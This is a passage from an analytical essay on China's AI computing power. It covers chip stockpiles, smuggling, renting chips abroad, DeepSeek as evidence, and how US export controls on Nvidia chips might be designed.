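The formula also treats an old chip as a perfect substitute for a new one. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while their power consumption doubled only every 15 years. Work per watt therefore grew by about 55% a year, and a data centre with a fixed power supply could do about 3.7 times as much with chips three years newer. China mostly has enough electricity to avoid the severe handicap that old chips would be where power is scarce. Electricity for an H100 server also costs less than 5% of the server's November 2026 rent, so owners have little reason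 to switch old chips off.

Companies can make a stockpile last longer by delaying less valuable work or by writing software that gets more out of each chip, as Tencent did when it began training its models on smaller clusters. But a national total doesn't show which companies own the chips. A start-up with no stockpile runs short on the first day of a ban, even if Tencent has chips to spare.

Tencent's case gives a rough idea of the delay. The company went from reporting enough training chips to reporting a shortage within about seven months of the April 2025 restriction on the H20. The formula gives a similar delay for a one-year reserve, but Tencent never disclosed the size of its stockpile, and Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy the H20 also reduced supply that autumn.

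### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This measure excludes memory speed, so an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 even though it is arguably the better chip for inference.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips Chinese companies had obtained by about the end of 2025, through every channel its author could identify, including rented chips in other countries. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, estimated the total from the computing needed to train and run China's models and got nearly the same number. The two compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both describe large uncertainties.

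The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies could use about 14% of that total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a lower estimate from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Rented chips probably account for most of the difference, because Epoch AI counts them in the country where they are installed. Without them, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's.

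China's official figures are in the same range. An H100 performs about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one EFLOPS is about a thousand H100s. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article linked to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s. The June 2026 figure equals about 2.2 million H100s. If these counts are consistent, capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 but grew by only 37% in the first half of 2026. The apparent slowdown could reflect scarcity or a change in what officials counted.

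None of these totals measures how many chips are running. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that delivered chips may take time to install, and ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out.

The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong would add a bit more than a quarter to the June 2026 total, equal to about three months of growth at the past year's pace.

### How much of it predates the rules

ChinaTalk's breakdown shows how much of China's computing power came from chips that companies bought legally before a rule stopped the sale.

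| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before October 2022, mostly A100s | 63,000 | 2% |
| Bought before October 2023, mostly A800s and H800s | 155,000 | 5% |
| Bought before April 2025, mostly H20s | 245,000 | 9% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The first three rows make up only about a sixth of the total. Their figures are the most reliable, because Nvidia's accounts show much of what it sold to China, whereas the estimate for rented chips could be from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The H20's share would be much larger in a count based on memory speed, since Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s.

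Even this sixth is far more than a stockpile, because most of the chips were in use soon after they arrived. By the end of 2025, two years after the United States banned the A800 and H800, all the chips Chinese companies had legally bought before that ban supplied only about 12% of the computing power inside China. Early purchases helped the companies through the first months of each ban, but China's computing power kept growing for years because new chips continued to arrive in other ways.

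Replenishment of this kind makes a reserve last longer. If other sources supply a fraction p of the chips a company would have bought, and grow as fast as its needs, a one-year reserve lasts

T = ln(1 + g / (1 − p)) / g

At China's recent growth rate, a stockpile that would otherwise last a company eight months lasts 13 if the company can replace half its purchases from other sources. It lasts about 11 months if those other supplies stay at their initial level while the company's needs grow.

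### Used chips and Chinese production

Refurbishment is the smallest of these sources. *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a report by the trade paper Digitimes that demand for second-hand A100s and H100s surged in 2025. Companies were stripping the cards down and rebuilding them into inference systems, which data centres bought even though the older chips were becoming less reliable. The article describes a repurposed A100 as more attractive than a new H20, but that is doubtful for inference because the H20 reads its memory about twice as fast.

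A used chip that moves from one Chinese company to another adds nothing to the country's total computing power, though it may be put to better use. The total rises only if the chip would otherwise have been idle or scrapped. There are also few old chips to revive. All the A100s that China legally bought before October 2022 amount to about 62,000 H100-equivalents, less than two weeks' growth at the recent pace.

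Domestic production matters far more. Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chipmakers, and Epoch AI expects it to make another 880,000 in 2026. For the mainland's stock to keep growing 2.77-fold a year from ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, it would have needed about 3.2 million more H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei could supply about 27% of those, so a one-year reserve would last ten months instead of eight.

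It is unclear whether Huawei can maintain even that share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. It expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese suppliers expand, but Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

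*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), makes a similar comparison with imports. Importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. CFR also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which suggest that perhaps a fifteenfold increase would have been enough in 2026. CFR was arguing for keeping the controls and exaggerated Huawei's weakness, though Huawei is also far behind Nvidia on Epoch AI's figures.

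### The grey market

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because smugglers hide their sales. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, but thought the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of all the computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

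Epoch AI estimates that the supply of smuggled chips tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. It grew about as fast as Chinese needs, partly because the H20 restriction gave buyers more reason to look for other chips. If a ban also increases smuggling, a stockpile lasts longer than its size suggests, because smuggled chips meet some of the demand.

Two other estimates also suggest that the trade is large. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of a server use about 1.25 kilowatts,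 that would be roughly 1.2 million H100s, towards the top of Epoch AI's range. Their figure also covers most of 2026, so it may well be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

Smuggled chips are probably less useful than the same number of legal ones. Nvidia doesn't service them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how many are in clusters large enough to train a leading model.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over a network without importing it, and until November 2026 this was generally legal. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented this way are the largest source of computing power for Chinese companies. They include some of Nvidia's newest models. Everlyn and colleagues expected the data centre capacity that Chinese companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts, not counting the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western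 cloud companies.

ChinaTalk doubts that these chips are useful for large-scale training because of network delay. This seems mistaken, since training tolerates distance better than inference does. A reader made a similar objection in the article's comments and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap in the rules.

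Nvidia acted before the government did. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. For example, a company that earns $80 million a year from Chinese customers and $20 million from others would have to cut its Chinese revenue to about $19 million, a fall of about three quarters, if it found no new business elsewhere. A company that already earns half its revenue outside China would have to change very little.

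The US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it has two main parts that affect renting:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China.
- Advanced chips also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States that meet certain conditions.

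BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. It said the five countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to Al Jazeera's *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Chinese customers can still rent from data centres on a small scale or under a licence, and Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

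### The rush to rent and the servers left behind

Chinese companies had some warning of the remote access rule. Before BIS issued it, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it was coming. On 12 November, a week before the rule took effect, Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people who said that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad. The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would push Washington to tighten the rules.

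One major Chinese cloud company had discussed internally whether to lock in overseas capacity, some companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). These are signs of buying ahead, though less dramatic than the headline suggests. Nobody reported a signed contract, and a week is very little time to negotiate one.

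Chips rented abroad also make a poor reserve. The US government has no easy way to take back a chip once it is in Shenzhen, but it can press a data centre in Malaysia to drop its Chinese customers, because the owner needs American chips, spare parts and often American loans. A company that signed a three-year lease in early November may therefore have a much less secure supply than one that bought the same chips and installed them in China.

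Early signs suggest that servers meant for Chinese customers now need different customers. Nanos and colleagues write that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. They also cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. The reports don't give the number of servers affected or mention any seller failing to find a buyer. Computing power is scarce worldwide, so other customers would probably take most of the chips.

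ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 36% of their computing power. If they lost that rented share, they could replace it inside China in about five months, assuming capacity there kept growing at its recent pace. Five months is optimistic because some of that growth has come from smuggling, which the US government is also trying to stop. On 23 November it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, and to six other companies in the region.

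Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimates that the American lead would double from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027 if the US government strictly enforced its rules on renting and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences. If the government instead let Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies, the lead would peak at sevenfold that year.

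Rhodium's scenarios don't separate the effect of the rental rule from those of the other two measures, but they suggest that reserves inside China would not protect Chinese companies for long if they could no longer be replenished from abroad. Later in the decade, the size of the American lead depends mainly on how quickly Chinese chip production grows. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium expects the lead in 2030 to be seventeenfold if production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly.

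## Whether stockpiling weakens or strengthens the case for chip controls

Opponents of the export controls cite Chinese stockpiles as proof that the controls fail, and supporters cite them as proof that the controls work, partly because the two camps rarely agree on what counts as success. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, analysts swing between praising and condemning the controls because nobody has defined success. The paper proposes measuring it by total computing power. By that measure, the controls work if China ends up with less computing power than it would have had without them, even if Chinese companies keep releasing good models.

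### Controls that buyers can see coming

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware limits achieve little. Chinese companies stock up whenever they expect a restriction, Nvidia designs a new chip just below each new threshold, and engineers write software that improves that chip's performance. Each rule therefore bans sales of a chip that buyers already own and leaves another on sale. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. They want Washington to instead identify specific dangerous uses of AI and keep testing how well models built on weak hardware perform in those uses.

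Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but not that it can do so cheaply. Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is only about 15% of the H100's, so Tencent must have used many more chips than an American company would have, or waited much longer.

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim accept that China stockpiled chips and blame slow regulators. US officials realised within a month or two that the October 2022 rule had a gap, but took until October 2023 to close it. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, according to CSIS, though not all of that was for AI chips. The plan to ban high-bandwidth memory leaked months before the rule, which CSIS compares to a government debating a surprise attack and compromising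 on "attacking without the surprise". Lin and Heim recommend writing broader rules and issuing them faster.

Some evidence suggests that buyers stockpile more when they have more notice. Huawei had about four months' warning of the memory ban and, by its own estimate, stockpiled a year's supply. The H20 restriction apparently came sooner than buyers expected, and they stockpiled at most two to three months' supply. The comparison is imperfect because Samsung could evidently produce extra memory faster than Nvidia could produce extra H20s. The rule on renting chips abroad also supports Lin and Heim's argument, because it took effect before anyone reported a Chinese company signing a new contract.

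But after four years of new rules, Chinese companies hardly need a leak to expect another rule. If they have many months of spare chips when the next unannounced restriction arrives, Gupta and colleagues will have been right, and faster rules will not help much. If they run short within weeks, the delays were to blame.

### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. The company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

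Critics of the controls saw this as a sign that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may have sped up China's progress, because Chinese engineers had to find ways to use limited computing power more efficiently.

The best-known reply was Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that month. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, so its low cost was about what one would expect. He also cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, perhaps a half to a third as many as a major American AI company. In his view, the controls were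 meant to keep millions of chips out of China, not a few tens of thousands.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, estimated how many chips of each kind DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, had. The last two columns convert these counts to H100-equivalents, treating an A100 as about a third of an H100 and an H20 as 0.15 of one.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China | Number | H100-equivalents | Share |
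|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 12% |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 36% |
| H20 | Still legal in January 2025 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 16% |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 | 10,000 | 36% |

If these numbers are right, nearly half of DeepSeek's computing power came from chips that it or High-Flyer had bought before a ban. Had the October 2023 rule been in force a year earlier, DeepSeek could not have legally bought the H800s it used to train V3. This supports Lin and Heim's view that the first rule was badly written, but it equally supports the view that governments usually write such rules badly.

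A better first rule might also have led to more smuggling. According to CSIS, there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale. The H100s in the table would probably have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* reports no technical evidence that DeepSeek evaded the controls and calculates that the company's methods could have achieved the claimed efficiency on H800s.

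Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* says that DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on "stockpiled" H800s. This is only loosely true. The company trained V3 about a year after the H800 ban, but it released other models in between, so the chips were probably in use for most of that time.

Supporters of the controls also disagree about DeepSeek. Amodei says the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so its success doesn't prove that chips are unimportant. CSIS quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. If DeepSeek had plenty of chips, Liang's complaint is poor evidence that the controls were working. The two claims fit together best if DeepSeek had enough chips to train V3 but too few for its later work.

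Later events mostly fit that reading. After R1 came out, DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it lacked the chips to serve so many people. The National Interest's *Dynamic Precision Export Control* attributes the delays in DeepSeek's next model, R2, to US rules and scarce supplies, made worse by Beijing's pressure to use Huawei's chips. In 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it designed to run on chips from two Chinese makers, Huawei and Cambricon.

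DeepSeek is therefore better evidence about the timing of the controls than about whether they limit China as a whole. No export rule could realistically prevent a training run on 2,048 chips. Amodei's test was whether China could get millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2025, more than a third of them rented abroad. On a literal reading of his test, the controls had already failed, although those chips were spread over many companies and the United States had several times as many.

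### What the queues show

Supporters of the controls often cite the behaviour of Chinese buyers. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge a shortage of computing power. Their orders also suggest a shortage. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Companies don't usually queue for chips they have plenty of, or pay several times the American price for them. If Chinese companies do both, the controls must be keeping chips from them.

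A long queue for chips in China may overstate how many chips companies there need, because some orders are inflated and others are insurance against the next ban. It may also be part of a worldwide queue, since American companies are waiting for chips too. CSIS reports that Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, has described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to take more of their money. In 2026 Huang expected Nvidia to sell at least $1 trillion worth of its newest chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand, according to the Institute for Progress.

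Rental prices are a better guide to a shortage than orders because a company has little reason to pay by the hour for computing it doesn't use. H100 rents around Beijing were no higher than abroad until the autumn of 2026, but Chinese and American rents for the B300 diverged after the November rule. If that gap lasts through 2027, it will be strong evidence that the controls are causing a shortage. If it closes while the rule is still enforced, the queues mostly reflected worldwide demand and nervous buyers.

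### Idle data centres and what China lacks

Few analysts say that restricting the supply of chips wouldn't hold China back, even though perhaps two fifths of the country's AI chip time has no user. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) comes closest, although it does not base its argument on the idle data centres. It says that Chinese companies do not need American chips because they can design good models around Chinese chips. It also says that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model, and that cheap energy and low prices matter more for that purpose than being a few months behind.

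However, the same commentary says that Chinese models are months behind because the controls limit their developers' computing power, and that those developers would be "delighted" to have more American chips. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they do not need them. The commentary supports a narrower claim, that China can get much of the economic benefit of AI without the best chips.

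The main reply is that the idle chips are the wrong kind or have the wrong owners. A laboratory that needs 10,000 well-connected chips cannot train its model on 100 county data centres with 100 chips each. Chinese commentators make a similar distinction. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the state-run Global Times (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026) that H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months. Chen expected more trouble when companies had to expand their clusters to train the next generation of models. Inference could move to Chinese chips more easily.

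This reply should get weaker as inference takes a larger share of demand, because smaller and slower clusters can then do more of the work. China's national computing network provides a test, since by 2026 it connected about 70% of the country's AI computing power and customers can at least find the idle chips. If those chips come into use and companies stop complaining of shortages, the main problem was poor organisation within China, and more imports would have made little difference. So far the evidence supports the reply, because H100 rental prices around Beijing rose by nearly half between June and November 2026 while many connected chips stayed idle.

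### Waste as a cost of the controls

Some supporters of the controls do not mind if China gets the chips, as long as it pays a high price for them. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, an expert named Sanders says that even with smuggling, the controls "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI, meaning that they raise China's costs more than America's. On this view, idle stockpiles are a benefit of the policy because they tie up money that China could have spent on training models.

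But deliberate stockpiling has cost Chinese companies very little. In April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were at most about 260,000 H20s ahead of their needs. At $12,000 a chip and a holding cost of 38% a year, keeping that many idle for three months costs about $300 million. By comparison, Tencent alone invested about $12 billion in one quarter of 2026. Nvidia lost far more, taking a $4.5 billion charge for the H20s and supplies it was left with.

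Chinese companies lose much more from having to use worse chips. They pay about 2.7 times as much for memory speed on an RTX PRO 5500 as they did on an H20 in early 2025, although a worldwide rise in memory prices explains part of the difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300, which Nvidia cannot sell to China, offers 5.16 times as much arithmetic speed per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. So Sanders is probably right about the differential cost, but most of that cost comes from the chips companies use every day.

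The wasted chips are also a poor argument for the controls because most of the waste has domestic causes. Even on generous assumptions, the controls account for only about 40% of the idle capacity in Chinese data centres. Some of that capacity is also a reserve, because in an emergency Beijing could order the owners to make their chips available for a national project. The chips would be useful for running models or for many small jobs, but much less useful for training one large model on several brands of chip in distant cities.

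A change in Chinese policy could help separate the effects of bad local incentives from those of the US controls. Since 2026, officials have reportedly approved only data-centre projects that already have customers, while the controls have stayed in place. If the new centres are busy when they open, local incentives caused most of the earlier waste. If they are also half empty because customers avoid the only chips they can get, the controls account for more of it.

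### The push towards Chinese chips

Huang argued for years that bans would backfire by forcing Chinese companies to innovate, and that the world was better off building its AI on American hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. His argument depends on software, because a developer who has spent a year adapting a model to Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia's. Each chip Huawei sells also helps pay for the next one. Nvidia gains if Washington believes this, but Chen makes the same prediction from the Chinese side, telling Global Times that Nvidia's advantage will shrink once customers can run their models reliably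 on other chips.

Yet when Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025 and of the H200 in 2026, Beijing held most of them back. Brookings compares this to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. China kept both out of domestic payments while a Chinese network, UnionPay, improved. It promised to open the market after losing a trade case in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024. Since China accepted years of worse card payments to protect UnionPay, it might well have protected Huawei regardless of US policy.

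Beijing was trying to replace foreign technology before the AI chip controls began. CSIS reports that by 2020, when Huawei was preparing to sell an AI chip made by TSMC, the Communist Party had already told government agencies and many state companies to make the switch within three years. US restrictions then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and many customers went to Nvidia instead. In that case, a US control delayed the move to Chinese chips.

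The later controls probably did strengthen Beijing's resolve. Washington had allowed the H20, restricted it and allowed it again within about two years, so Chinese officials had good reason to think it might reverse itself on the H200 too. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research institute under China's commerce ministry, described the pattern to Global Times: "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses." Chris McGuire of CFR offered a different explanation in December 2025, writing that Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get a better chip. Washington then offered a much better one and Beijing still limited imports, so bargaining can't be its only motive.

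Both governments have been inconsistent. In November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry complained that the new US rules undermined the market and disrupted supply chains, while the Chinese government was keeping out hundreds of thousands of American chips. The head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS then restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.

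Nvidia changed its position most abruptly. Stan reported that in October 2026 it was still calling the controls "outdated". Huang resigned the next month, and within days his interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was making "major changes in our marketplace". The company no longer seemed willing to make Huang's argument, although nobody had refuted it.

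In the short run, the argument matters less than either side suggests because Huawei can't replace Nvidia. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. In the long run, Huang may well be right. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* concludes that the controls delay a Chinese alternative but also make it inevitable.

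The best test would be a year in which Nvidia and Huawei both had chips in stock and Chinese companies could choose freely between them. If companies that had adapted their models to Huawei's chips kept buying them, the controls would have helped create a lasting competitor to Nvidia. In 2026, Huawei was sold out and Beijing was limiting imports, so the millions of orders for Nvidia's workstation card reflected need more than preference.

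### Choices in writing the next rule

Suppose Chinese companies normally buy 50,000 of a certain chip a month, and the manufacturer can make 100,000 a month for them. If Washington announces a ban four months ahead, they can stockpile an extra 200,000 chips, or four months' normal purchases. If the ban takes effect the day it is announced, they can't stockpile any extra. But buyers who have learned to expect sudden bans will keep a permanent reserve, as the gas model predicts, and the manufacturer may be left with chips it made for them. BIS could avoid part of this problem by capping each customer's purchases at their past monthly level from the day it proposes a rule. It would still have to write the proposal quickly and in secret, which is difficult for an agency that CSIS says has fewer than 600 employees to oversee all kinds of dual-use exports.

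Regulators also have to decide how good a chip to leave on sale. In 2022, US officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that fell below their threshold, leaving Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime. They did not realise that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. CSIS reports that each A100 contained tiny electrical fuses for disabling faulty parts, and that Nvidia could blow some of them to slow the links between chips and sell the result as an A800.

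Leaving a slightly weaker chip on sale reduces stockpiling, because a company with a good substitute has less to lose from a cut-off. It also reduces demand for smuggled chips. But Chinese companies buy the substitute in large numbers and use it, as they did with about 1.5 million H20s. This adds to China's computing power, so smaller stockpiles do not justify the policy if Washington's aim is to limit that power.

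A fixed threshold gives companies another reason to stockpile, because the best legal chip stops improving. If its price doesn't fall either, a chip bought early loses little value in storage. For a company whose costs would triple after a cut-off, the break-even rule then favours buying a year ahead if the chance of a cut-off is above 6.5%, instead of about 17%. *Dynamic Precision Export Control* calls for controls that change with the technology instead of switching between bans and permission. If the limit rose every year on a published schedule, companies would have more reason to wait for next year's chip. But China would also get better chips every year, and the schedule would discourage stockpiling only if buyers believed that the next president would keep to it.

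Quotas, such as the cap of 100,000 chips per company in the H200 licences, limit stockpiles. But a company that expects Washington to withdraw its licence has a strong reason to use its whole quota at once. American officials must also consider whether a Chinese order would take chips from American customers, so licences are likely to be hardest to get when chips are scarce. That gives Chinese companies a reason to buy more than they need when chips are plentiful. BIS could instead release each quota in instalments and require proof that the buyer has installed one batch before it allows the next to be shipped, though Beijing might refuse to let anyone check.

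More H200 sales could add to the chips in use or only to the stockpile. Hoarding has not been the main result so far, although Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* predicted that if Washington eased the controls, Chinese state companies and the military would hoard chips in case it tightened them again. Several internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each and presumably used them, since they were short of training chips. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, enough for at most about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. That is far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong, so Chinese companies had probably not paid for most of those.

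The Institute for Progress reports that when Nvidia paused H200 production in March 2026 to wait for Beijing's approval, it used the capacity to make newer chips for American customers. Each H200 that Nvidia made for China and could not deliver therefore probably left American customers with less computing power.

If Beijing lifted its limits and Nvidia delivered the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January, the mainland's AI computing power would nearly double from its June 2026 level. Many of the chips would be stockpiled at first, but at its recent pace of growth, China would put them all to use in about eight months if it added no others. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it sold China no chips and stopped all smuggling, but less than four times as much if it sold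 the B30A, a stronger chip than the H200 that Trump declined to approve.

Who receives the chips matters as much as how many Nvidia sells, because chips don't help Chinese AI until they are used. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would use most of theirs quickly, while a county government without customers might leave them idle for years. The US government has licensed the companies most likely to use the chips well, which is efficient but a strange choice if it wants to limit China's computing power.
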